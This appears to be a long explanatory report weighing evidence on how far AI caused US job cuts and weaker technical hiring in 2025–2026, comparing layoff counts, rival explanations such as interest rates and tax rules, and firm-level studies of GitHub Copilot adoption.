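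The 2025 figures are the best evidence that the number of layoffs attributed to AI depends on how employers label them. In the first half of the year, employers attributed about 20,000 cuts to "technological updates" and only 75 to AI by name. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that some of the first group were AI layoffs. His firm's full-year total for technological updates was 20,219, so employers reported almost none in the second half, while cuts attributed to AI rose to nearly 55,000. Some of that rise was therefore probably a change of vocabulary. But the AI total was well over twice the total for technological updates, so relabeling can't explain all of it.

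Employers could also have attributed to AI some cuts that they would previously have put in other categories, such as restructuring. Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. All other cuts fell by about 251,000, or 31%, even excluding those that Challenger linked to the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut the federal workforce in 2025. Relabelling could explain this pattern, but so could a real increase in AI layoffs during a year when fewer shops and factories closed.

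Fortune (2026) reports on a sceptical analysis by the consultancy Oxford Economics. In the first eleven months of 2025, AI accounted for only 4.5% of announced cuts, while employers blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI. By the end of October 2026 the gap had almost closed, with 130,531 cuts blamed on market conditions and 121,401 on AI. The article also cites the management scholar Peter Cappelli, who points out that companies often say they expect AI to cover the work, not that it already does. His objection still holds for Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 and Visa's plan to reshape work.

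An executive may lay people off in the sincere belief that AI agents will soon do their work. AI is then a cause of the layoffs, and citing it is honest, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. But there is no productivity gain yet to offset the job losses, and if the gain never arrives, the company will have too few people.

A few companies have slowed or reversed their AI-driven cuts. Klarna, which lends money to online shoppers, slowed its cuts after deciding they had gone too far, HR Dive reported in 2025. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia apologised and reversed 45 customer service job cuts it had made after introducing an AI voice bot. These cases are evidence of misjudgment more than of AI washing, since a company that had only used AI as an excuse would have no reason to bring people back when the AI failed. Both companies are lenders rather than large technology companies,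 and a few reversals are little evidence of how common such mistakes are.

Laid-off workers blame AI much less often than employers do. In a Gallup survey from the first quarter of 2026, reported by Forkast, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main cause. Employers blamed AI for about 13% of the cuts they announced that quarter. Forkast warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a company may tell a worker that the reason is restructuring but record the cut as an AI efficiency. Gallup's survey also includes people who lost jobs at restaurants and small builders, which rarely announce layoffs.

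Employers can blame AI for cuts it didn't cause and give other reasons for cuts it did, and these errors can partly cancel out. Suppose employers would have made half of the 142,393 cuts they attributed to AI anyway, and AI caused a tenth of the roughly 550,000 they explained in other ways. AI would then have caused about 71,000 + 55,000 = 126,000 announced cuts, which is close to the published figure. Under other assumptions, the true number could be much lower or higher. The second sense of "offset" requires that AI cause no additional layoffs. Salesforce and Block probably don't meet that condition if their chief executives' accounts are accurate, but Amazon's and Microsoft's own statements suggest that those companies do.

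### Attempts to require disclosure

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing advance notice of a mass layoff whether technological innovation or automation contributed to it. By early 2026, none of the companies that had filed notices, including Amazon, had said that it did.

AI may have caused few layoffs, at least in New York during that period, or executives may be more careful on a government form than they are with investors. Amazon's answer, at least, is consistent with what Jassy told investors. Companies can also easily answer no to the question even when AI played a part. For example, if AI lets a team of ten do the work of twelve and the company closes two positions in a reorganisation, a manager can honestly attribute the layoff to the reorganisation.

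US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. That last number would cover hiring freezes, which Challenger's count leaves out. Connecticut, Illinois and California have advanced their own AI workforce bills, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *What the Challenger Data Actually Establishes About AI Displacement* (2026).

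All of these rules would still rely on employers to judge what AI had caused, but neither companies nor outsiders can observe how many people a company would have employed without AI. Andy Challenger expects regulation to make companies more careful about what they announce and to make the effect of AI on jobs harder to track. The number of layoffs blamed on AI could then fall even if the number it causes stays the same.

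## What besides AI could explain the job cuts and slower hiring?

Job postings in the US occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so generative AI can hardly have started the slowdown in hiring. Technology companies had just hired very fast, interest rates were rising, and a new tax rule had made engineers more expensive. Most of these causes should have faded by 2025, so it is less clear that they can explain the job cuts of 2025 and 2026.

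### Over-hiring during the pandemic

If a company hires for growth that never comes, it ends up with more staff than work. It can lay off the surplus or wait for people to leave. If over-hiring explains the cuts, they should have started when pandemic growth slowed in 2022, been deepest at the companies that had hired fastest, and stopped once staff numbers matched the work again.

The first wave of cuts fits this explanation well. Amazon doubled its headcount in two years and then shrank, while Apple had neither a hiring boom nor a fall in headcount. Richter adds that many Amazon workers quit during the boom, so the company must have hired far more people than the 810,000 it added to its headcount. Hiring that fast probably led to more bad matches between workers and jobs than usual, which would give a company reason to keep replacing workers even after its headcount had stopped changing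 much.

How long a surplus of staff lasts depends on how quickly the company's work grows. Suppose a company had 1,000 engineers at the end of 2019 and needed 5% more each year, but had 1,300 by the end of 2022. If it stayed at that size, it would need all 1,300 by spring 2025. If its needs grew by only 3% a year, that would take until late 2028. Anyone who blames a 2026 layoff on pandemic over-hiring is therefore assuming that the company's need for staff has grown slowly since.

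Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records covering millions of US workers to see how much of the decline only reversed the boom. They compare employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points or so of that fall reversed the boom, which had unwound by November 2022. The relative decline then continued for more than three years, taking the most exposed group about 17 points below its pre-pandemic position.

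The losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues find among young workers hardly change when the researchers leave out technology firms. This is good evidence that over-hiring isn't the only cause of those losses across the economy, but weaker evidence about Meta or Microsoft, because the result hardly depends on technology firms. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) tests several rival explanations, including the end of the hiring boom, on workers under 30. In every test, the estimated decline remains at least half its original size.

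### Higher interest rates

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates can reduce hiring even at a company with plenty of cash. Software can take years to earn back what it cost to build, so higher rates make new projects less attractive. A project that will bring in $1 million in ten years is worth about $820,000 today at an interest rate of 2%, but $508,000 at 7%. Higher rates also make it harder for start-ups to raise money, which leaves them less to spend on the cloud services and advertising they buy from large technology companies.

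*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that higher interest rates explain the slump in entry-level hiring better than AI does. Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI tools. They analysed more than 238 million US job postings and found that postings peaked in spring 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates. Almost half of the later fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI launched the business version of ChatGPT that August, and few large companies could have reorganised their work around AI before then.

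Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to target junior jobs. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. They find that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as one would expect from a general freeze.

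But their argument fits 2022 and 2023 better than later years. Interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, while the gap between exposed and unexposed young workers kept widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Among those jobs, exposed and unexposed occupations are more alike in how much they depend on new entrants, so ageing is less likely to explain the gap.

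The two sides cite the same 2020 study of who loses work when interest rates rise. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it as evidence that easily automated jobs suffer most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, use its data to show that AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive to rates on average, since jobs such as construction are very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The jobs that looked easy to automate before chatbots were probably different from those now exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* estimates a gap of 17.9 points for young workers, or 17.8 after accounting for rate sensitivity. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so this isn't a strong test for software.

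Education matters more than interest rates in these estimates. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to about 9 points. That could mean that something other than AI hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is best at replacing textbook knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of the timing argument. Once they allow for shocks that hit each firm as a whole, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that the earlier falls were at least partly due to other causes. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), finds that early-career employment in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 points.

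Some of the weakness predates both AI and higher rates. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses millions of LinkedIn profiles to show that graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts. The class of 2021 graduated near the height of the technology hiring boom, so over-hiring doesn't easily explain its lower entry rate either.

### The tax rule for software development

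Until 2022, US companies could deduct the full cost of developing software from that year's taxable income. A provision of the 2017 tax law then made them spread the deduction over five years for domestic work and, as Thomson Reuters explains, over 15 years for foreign work. Because the first year counted as half a year, a company could deduct only 10% of its domestic costs that year, 20% in each of the next four years, and the last 10% in the sixth.

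A company with $100 million in yearly revenue that spends all of it on US software engineers would make no profit and, under the old rule, owe no tax. Under the new rule, at the 21% corporate tax rate, it would owe $18.9 million for 2022, $14.7 million for 2023 and $10.5 million for 2024. The bill shrinks as deductions from earlier years build up, but the company may run out of money first.

Quartz argues that the change was connected to Meta's "Year of Efficiency" and Microsoft's 10,000 layoffs of January 2023, which came just after it. LeadDev collected estimates of the jobs lost that range from 20,000 to 500,000, which suggests that nobody has measured the losses well.

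The best evidence on the limit to R&D tax deductions covers research spending rather than jobs. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) compares US firms that fell under the rule because their financial year ended in December 2022 with firms whose year had ended a month or more earlier. The rule raised the affected firms' cash tax rates by about 10 percentage points and cut their research spending by 4.5% on average. Firms with easy access to money largely kept up their research and reduced share buybacks and capital investment instead. The largest technology companies surely belong in that group, so the rule is a better explanation for layoffs at start-ups than at Microsoft or Meta. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, also doubts that the rule was the main cause of weak hiring and gives more weight to the end of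 near-zero interest rates.

Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research on 4 July 2025, two days after Microsoft announced 9,000 job cuts. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) explains that the new law covers costs from the start of 2025, but companies must still spread deductions for foreign research over several years. Microsoft's research and development headcount still fell by 3,000 in the year after the change. Engineering jobs should have begun to recover if the old rule had been the main thing holding them back.

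### Offshoring and fewer managers

Engineers in India cost much less than engineers in the United States, so a company can save money by moving jobs there without automating anything. Employment would then fall at home and rise abroad, and the company's total headcount might not change. About 58% of the multinationals that Raymond and Dillon studied already employed at least one technical worker in India in 2021 and 2022.

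AI can make offshoring either easier or less necessary. A coding assistant can help engineers abroad understand unfamiliar code and written instructions, but it can also automate the well-defined tasks that companies tend to send abroad. There is little evidence of a large shift of work overseas. Microsoft's workforce shrank both abroad and in the United States in the year to June 2026, and Raymond and Dillon find no move toward India among firms that adopted Copilot. The tax rule also discouraged US companies from offshoring because its terms were harsher for foreign research.

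Removing management layers should produce another pattern, with losses among experienced staff who write little code. Fortune (2025) described the 14,000 people in Amazon's October 2025 cut as middle managers, and Google removed more than a third of the managers of its small teams. But this can explain only a limited number of job cuts. If a company with 1,000 engineers goes from one manager for every five engineers to one for every eight, it needs 125 managers instead of 200. That removes 75 of 1,200 jobs, or about 6%, and a company can't repeat it every year. Having fewer managers also gives a company no reason to hire fewer graduates.

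### Paying for data centres

Meta plans capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). If each of the 8,000 people it cut cost $400,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, the company would save $3.2 billion a year, which is just over 2% of the planned spending, and the share stays small under other assumptions.

| Assumed yearly cost per person | Yearly saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of 2026 capital expenditure |
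|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $2.0 billion | 1.4% to 1.5% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.2% to 2.4% |
| $600,000 | $4.8 billion | 3.3% to 3.6% |

Meta's job cuts can't pay for its data centres. Its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, so $3.2 billion would cover about eight days of it. Even cutting all 78,865 people it employed at the end of 2025 would save only about $31.5 billion a year at $400,000 each, which is less than that quarter's spending.

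Job cuts can still make the company's accounts look better. Companies record payroll as an operating expense straight away, but spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life as depreciation. If equipment lasts five years, $16 billion of it adds $3.2 billion a year to expenses. The payroll saving would therefore offset a year's depreciation on about 11% of Meta's 2026 capital expenditure, even though it equals only about 2% of that expenditure.

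Investors watch the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, separately from capital expenditure. Meta's margin was 40% in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was about 35%, even excluding a large legal charge, based on figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Saving $0.8 billion a quarter would have added about 1.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the decline. It would also have covered more than a third of that quarter's negative free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) of $2.1 billion.

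Executives under pressure over margins could reasonably want the savings from a job cut, so Meta's statement that its cut would help offset its investments is believable. But this pressure doesn't force a company to reduce headcount. Alphabet added about 8,000 employees in the first half of 2026 while adding about $77 billion of physical assets.

The pressure may grow, since depreciation continues for years after the spending. Gerut reports a forecast that technology companies' infrastructure spending will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

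### Cuts made before the gains arrive

Some companies cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives around the world for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI and 21% had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people.

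A survey of 734 finance executives at about the same time had different results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that large firms attributed almost no change in employment to AI in 2025 and expected a fall of 0.7% in 2026. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. The executives reported the effects of using AI, so someone who had cut jobs before using it much could truthfully answer that it had no effect.

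The finance executives also believed that AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' revenue and staffing figures implied. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the gains were more of a wish than a reality. Baslandze and colleagues think some of the revenue from those gains will come later.

The research firm Gartner found that 80% of the large companies it surveyed had reduced staff after starting automation projects. CIO (2026) reports that companies with high returns from those projects had cut at about the same pace as companies with low or negative returns. If companies were cutting staff because of gains they had already made from automation, one might expect those with high returns to cut more, unless their success also brought in more work.

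In headcount data, job cuts made after AI has raised productivity look the same at first as cuts made in expectation of a gain. Suppose a company expects output per engineer to rise 25% and goes from 1,000 engineers to 800. If output has already risen that much, the 800 can do the old workload. If the gain turns out to be 8%, the company needs about 926 engineers and is 126 short. Projects then slip, or the company pays for overtime and contractors or starts rehiring.

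A researcher would therefore need to know whether the productivity gains or the job cuts came first. If a company cuts jobs after the gains arrive, output per engineer rises before headcount falls, but if it cuts in anticipation of them, output per engineer rises later or not at all. Researchers can't use revenue per employee to distinguish the two cases, because it jumps in both.

Anticipation of AI can also distort comparisons between firms. A company may freeze hiring because its executives have read about coding agents, even though its engineers don't have them yet. If firms without the tools are cutting jobs for the same reason, comparing them with adopters understates AI's total effect on jobs.

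### Telling the causes apart

The table sets out what one would expect to see if each cause were acting alone.

| Cause | Timing | Junior or senior | Coding or other work | Home or offshore | Adopters or non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools in use | From 2023, growing | Mostly junior | Mostly coding | Could be either | Adopters |
| Expected AI gains | Before output rises | Whoever executives expect AI to replace | Whatever they expect AI to do | Could be either | Both |
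| Over-hiring | From 2022, then fading | Both | Wherever hiring was fastest | Wherever hiring was fastest | Whoever hired fastest |
| Interest rates | From spring 2022, easing later | Both, but young workers' numbers fall most | Both | Both | Both |
| Tax rule | 2022 to 2024 | Both | Coding and research | Offshore hit harder | Both, mainly firms short of cash |
| Offshoring | Gradual | Both | Work that can move | Home falls, offshore grows | Both |
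| Fewer managers | One-off | Senior | Management | Both | Both |
| Capital expenditure | Rises with AI spending | Both | Both | Both | Firms building data centres |

Researchers still disagree about whether demand for junior staff has fallen more than demand for senior staff. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) contrasts two studies. One found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, while Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior job postings fell in parallel. Both could be right, since the first counts employees at firms that adopted AI and the second counts job postings across the economy.

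The last column is the most promising for isolating AI's effect, because interest rates and most of the other causes affect firms whether or not they use AI. Over-hiring is the exception. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of Copilot had been hiring faster than other firms before Copilot existed, so they may have had more surplus staff to cut.

Causes can also combine. Suppose the invented company enters 2023 with 100 engineers too many, and 60 leave every year. It replaces none of them in 2023 and 20 in 2024, which uses up the surplus. In 2025 it would normally replace all 60, but its engineers now have coding agents, so it hires only 20 and leaves out the 40 graduates it would otherwise have hired. Over-hiring explains the slow hiring in the first two years and AI explains it in the third, but from outside it looks like a single three-year slump.

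Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough to cut jobs. High interest rates might lead a company to cancel a graduate programme that it would have cancelled anyway because of AI. Removing only one cause would save no jobs, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the losses. Executives may not separate AI from the economy either. The Work Forward reports that two-thirds of chief executives in a December survey were freezing hiring because of uncertainty about the economy and AI together.

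## What happens to hiring when a firm adopts an AI coding assistant?

Firms that bought GitHub Copilot later hired fewer technical workers than other firms did, but ended up employing more of them. Neither difference measures Copilot's effect, because the firms that bought it were already following different trends. Raymond and Dillon, who found a way around this problem, estimate that adopting Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29% after a year, with a margin of error from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

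### Why adopters and non-adopters are hard to compare

The study covers 5,414 multinational firms that were already customers of GitHub, where software teams store their code and review each other's changes. Together they employ about 38% of the US programming workforce. By mid-2025, 62% of them had bought Copilot. The buyers already differed from the other firms before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023.

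| Before Copilot's launch | Firms that later adopted | Firms that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Technical workers, share of staff | 14.2% | 10.1% |
| Junior workers, share of staff | 57.7% | 62.8% |
| Hires per month, share of staff | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| Growth in software engineers, 2021–2022 | 15.6% | 9.6% |

Technical hiring at the firms that later adopted Copilot surged in 2021 and slowed sharply through 2022. Comparing their later hiring with that boom makes Copilot seem to have reduced hiring. But their headcount still includes the people they hired during the boom, so comparing headcount makes Copilot seem to have created jobs.

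| Simple comparison with non-adopters | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each firm adopted Copilot | −5% | +2% |
| Before and after ChatGPT's release | −10% | +7% |

A study could therefore report that AI destroys engineering jobs or that it creates them, depending on which column it used.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Engineers at a large company usually need approval from lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers before they can install a new tool. GitHub's customers already brought these people together about once a year to review their contracts, which made it a convenient time to buy Copilot.

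Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's records from December 2022, a month before Copilot went on sale to businesses, to find the next review date that GitHub and each firm had already set. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to buy Copilot sooner than a firm with a review in October, for reasons probably unrelated to its hiring plans.

The reviews affected when firms adopted Copilot. Before a review, about 4% of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and this rate jumped in the month of the review. A year later, the share of firms with Copilot was about 20 percentage points higher than it would have been without the review.

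Firms with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of junior staff. Those with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had originally pursued the biggest accounts at the start of the calendar year. When Raymond and Dillon allowed trends to differ by firm size and industry, the results barely changed.

### How a 7.6% fall becomes 29%

Twelve months after a review, firms hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than they would have without it. That figure averages all reviewed firms, including those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that still didn't buy it. If a review affects hiring only by getting some firms to adopt Copilot, the whole drop must come from the roughly 20% of firms that adopted because of it, and their hiring must have fallen by about five times the average.

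Dividing 7.6% by 20% gives 38%, though, not 29%. Part of the gap arises because the division uses logarithms, which behave differently from percentages when changes are large. The rest arises because the 7.6% comes from monthly data and the 29% from quarterly data, in which hiring fell slightly less and adoption rose slightly more.

| A year after the review | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
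| Change in log hiring | −0.079 | −0.073 |
| The same change as a percentage | −7.6% | −7.0% |
| Rise in the share of firms with Copilot | 19.3 points | 21.5 points |
| Change in log hiring ÷ rise in adoption | −0.409 | −0.340 |
| Effect of adopting, as a percentage | −34% | −29% |

A firm that adopted an AI coding assistant because of its review hired about 29% fewer technical workers than it otherwise would have (e^(−0.340) ≈ 0.71). For a firm that used to hire 55 people a quarter, that means hiring about 39.

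The evidence that hiring fell at all is moderately good. The monthly estimate of 7.6% has a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%, which barely excludes zero, and the interval for the quarterly estimate of 7.0% includes zero. The size of the effect among adopters is much less certain, because dividing the estimate by a fifth also multiplies its margin of error by about five.

Firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. Open technical job postings fell by 14% after a review, while the time each one stayed open didn't detectably change. The 14% estimate is imprecise.

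### Why headcount barely moved

Technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after a review, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is compatible with a large fall in hiring because a year's hires are only a fraction of a firm's employees.

The average firm in the study had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. If hiring falls by 7.6% and departures don't change, the firm makes about 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, and ends the year with 2% fewer technical workers than it otherwise would have. This probably overstates the first-year loss, because hiring fell gradually. Adding up the separate estimates for each month gives a shortfall of about seven people, less than 1% of technical headcount.

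A firm whose hiring fell by the full 29% would hire about 62 fewer people over a year, or 7% to 8% of its technical staff. A drop that size would be obvious at one company but is hard to detect in an average over firms that mostly didn't change their decision about Copilot. The flat headcount is therefore weak evidence of an offset in the first sense (headcount). If the hiring shortfall continued, headcount would fall further behind each year.

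Separations, which bear on the second sense (layoffs), were 3% higher a year after a review, well within the margin of error. Raymond and Dillon conclude that layoffs were not an important way these firms adjusted. But when they scale up the quarterly figure to the firms that adopted because of a review, they get a 17% rise, with an interval from a 28% fall to an 89% rise. The study gives no good reason to think that Copilot caused layoffs, but it can't rule out a substantial number. The data also don't separate layoffs from resignations, so a rise in one could hide a fall in the other.

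### Which jobs firms stopped filling

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon used the AI model Claude to score how much of each job consisted of coding, based on LinkedIn job descriptions from before Copilot's launch. Software engineers scored highest, at 47%, followed by application developers, data engineers and quality assurance engineers. Infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers scored between 5% and 19%.

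After a review, junior hiring fell in all four of the roles with the most coding and rose in the four with the least, although the estimates for individual roles are noisy. Experienced hiring showed no such pattern. The difference between junior and experienced hiring across these roles is the study's strongest statistical result, and a general hiring freeze would not easily explain it.

Among firms that adopted an AI coding assistant because of a review, junior software engineering hires fell by about 40%. The interval runs from a fall of 72% to a rise of 1%, so the direction is more certain than the size. The share of junior technical hires who entered coding-heavy roles fell from 72% to an estimated 52%. About half of that drop comes from an apparent rise in junior hiring for the other roles. Without that rise, the share would have fallen only to about 61%.

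Novices' larger productivity gains don't protect them from weaker hiring. Junior engineers often write small, well-defined pieces of code, which an experienced colleague can now produce with Copilot instead of delegating. Experienced engineers also design systems and take responsibility for how the parts fit together, so a tool that writes code replaces less of their work. Both groups work on the same software, so a change in how much the firm builds can't by itself explain why hiring diverged between them.

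Hires of experienced software engineers did not detectably fall. The point estimate is a 15% decline, but the interval runs from −56% to +64%, which is too wide to show that hiring was stable. After a review, firms hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of experienced positions they filled internally didn't detectably change. External junior hires fell by about 9%, so experienced engineers who applied from outside may have fared no better than graduates.

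Firms also seem to have raised their requirements. Across all firms that had a review, newly hired experienced engineers averaged 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctorate. But only about 19% of these firms had adopted the assistant because of the review. If they account for the whole change, their new hires would have had almost seven more years of experience, on top of a previous average of 8.7, which is hard to believe. The true change is probably smaller, especially since about half the profiles don't give the year of the degree.

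The evidence that hiring didn't shift toward India is even weaker. Technical hiring fell by about 6% in India and 3% domestically after a review, but the interval for India runs from −35% to +36%, so the study could easily have missed a shift.

### How much of the hiring slump was due to Copilot?

Average technical hiring at the firms in the study fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. The estimated effect of adoption is also a 29% fall, but the match is a coincidence. How much of the overall fall is due to Copilot depends on which firms the estimate applies to.

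| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm had the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only firms that adopted because of a review cut hiring | about 3 | 19% |
| Every firm that adopted cut hiring equally | 8.1 | 51% |

Raymond and Dillon infer that other shocks caused at least half of the decline. This is plausible, but the last row is not a true upper limit. Firms that rushed to buy Copilot may have cut hiring more than firms that waited for a review, although the early buyers may also have found more new work for their engineers. The wide margin of error in the original estimates also applies to all three rows.

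The monthly hiring rate also fell by a third at firms that never bought Copilot during the study, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. This is evidence that causes other than adopting Copilot mattered a great deal.

### Could something else about the reviews have reduced hiring?

The 29% figure depends on the assumption that contract reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. That assumption could be wrong if companies review their GitHub contracts at the same time as they set budgets or hiring targets. Raymond and Dillon tested this by pretending that each review had taken place a year earlier, before Copilot's launch. They found no statistically significant effect on hiring.

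That test offers limited reassurance because it could cover only two quarters after the pretend reviews, while most of the fall after the real reviews came in the third and fourth quarters. The estimates at two quarters are also fairly close, with a 3% fall after the pretend reviews and a 5% fall after the real ones, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

Other tests are more convincing. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after a review, though it probably would have if firms had frozen hiring generally. Hiring of technical workers who write little code didn't fall either. The timing also fits Copilot as the cause better than an annual budget, since a new budget would probably reduce hiring sooner.

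Even so, firms often decide at a review to change how many GitHub licences they buy, and each licence is for one person. A manager deciding how many licences the company needs might also reconsider how many junior programmers to hire. None of the tests fully rules this out.

The comparison group is another weakness. The twelve-month estimates compare firms that have had a review with firms still waiting for one, whose first review came after 2023. Most customers have a review about once a year, so this second group is probably small, and its members may be unusual in other ways.

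The employment figures come from Revelio Labs, which compiles them mostly from LinkedIn profiles and adjusts for people who are slow to update theirs. A fifth of the firms file annual reports with US regulators. For those firms, yearly changes in Revelio's headcounts had a correlation of 0.58 with changes in the reported headcounts, a useful but loose match. People checked 100 firms that Revelio's software had matched to GitHub customers and found 17 errors. Such mistakes probably add noise to the results more than they bias them, unless they are more common for firms with early reviews.

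Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells Copilot. Because of that connection, the study could use purchase records that outsiders rarely see. Microsoft might welcome the finding that Copilot didn't detectably increase separations, but it has less reason to welcome the finding that junior hiring fell 40%.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to the largest technology companies. Only a quarter of the firms are in information technology, and each firm counts equally, so a company the size of Alphabet would affect the estimates no more than one with a few hundred employees.

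### Why other firm-level studies disagree

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, also find that employment falls mainly among junior workers. They examined 281,111 US firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters after the start of 2023, while senior employment continued to grow.

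Slower hiring explains the decline. Adopters hired about four fewer junior workers a quarter, and fewer junior workers left these firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80% of an average of 5.06 junior hires. But that average seems to cover all the firms in the study, and adopters are much larger than the rest. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the drop was probably closer to 25% of their junior hiring.

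Tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior job advertisements after ChatGPT's release, but not in their senior ones. There was no sign that junior workers were taking over senior tasks instead. This supports the idea that AI replaces part of what junior workers do, although the result for junior workers alone is only marginally significant.

The main difficulty is that junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, but many of these firms did not advertise for an AI specialist until 2024 or 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. The end of the hiring boom could also explain the decline, since it would affect the same kinds of firm. But Hosseini and Lichtinger find that adopters' junior employment had not grown unusually fast beforehand, and that adopters had not been more sensitive than other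 firms to earlier interest rate surprises. When they line firms up by the date of their first advertisement, junior employment is flat for the two years before that date and starts to fall about two quarters after it.

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about junior hiring. It finds that firms with Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mostly because of entry-level hires. The study compared about 26,000 enterprises between 2018 and 2024, and the increase for entry-level engineers was 6.6%, according to *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Amor's interview with Carpanelli. The effect was larger at firms that used Copilot more widely.

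| | Raymond and Dillon | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Baird and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of adoption | Copilot licence | Advertisement for an AI specialist | Copilot licence |
| Comparison | Earlier and later contract reviews | Adopters and non-adopters | Adopters and similar non-adopters |
| Outcome | Number of hires | Number of employees and hires | Chance of making any hire in a month |
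| Junior workers | Software engineering hires down 40% | Employment down 9% | Chance of a hire up 6.6% |
| Data end | June 2025 | March 2025 | 2024 |

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. If a firm hires ten engineers in January and none in February, it hires in half of its months. If it instead hires three in each month, it hires in every month, but its total falls by 40%. Raymond and Dillon detect a change in how many technical workers firms hire in a month but not in whether they hire any, though the margin of error on the latter is wide enough to include an increase like the one that Baird and colleagues report.

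Baird and colleagues compare adopters with firms that looked similar, but a firm that expects to grow may buy Copilot and hire engineers for the same reason. They found no sign that adopters' share prices had been doing better, but many expansion plans would not show up in a share price. Carpanelli told Amor that early adopters tend to be better resourced and more technically mature, and that the increase in hiring partly reflects this. The contract review method is less prone to this problem because it doesn't depend on which firms wanted Copilot most.

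But that method measures the effect only on firms that adopted Copilot when a review made it easy, leaving out those that would have bought it regardless. If the firms left out used it to build more software and the others used it to save money, both studies could be right about the firms they describe. The starting dates may also matter, since Baird and colleagues begin in 2018 and Raymond and Dillon begin in 2021, near the top of the hiring boom.

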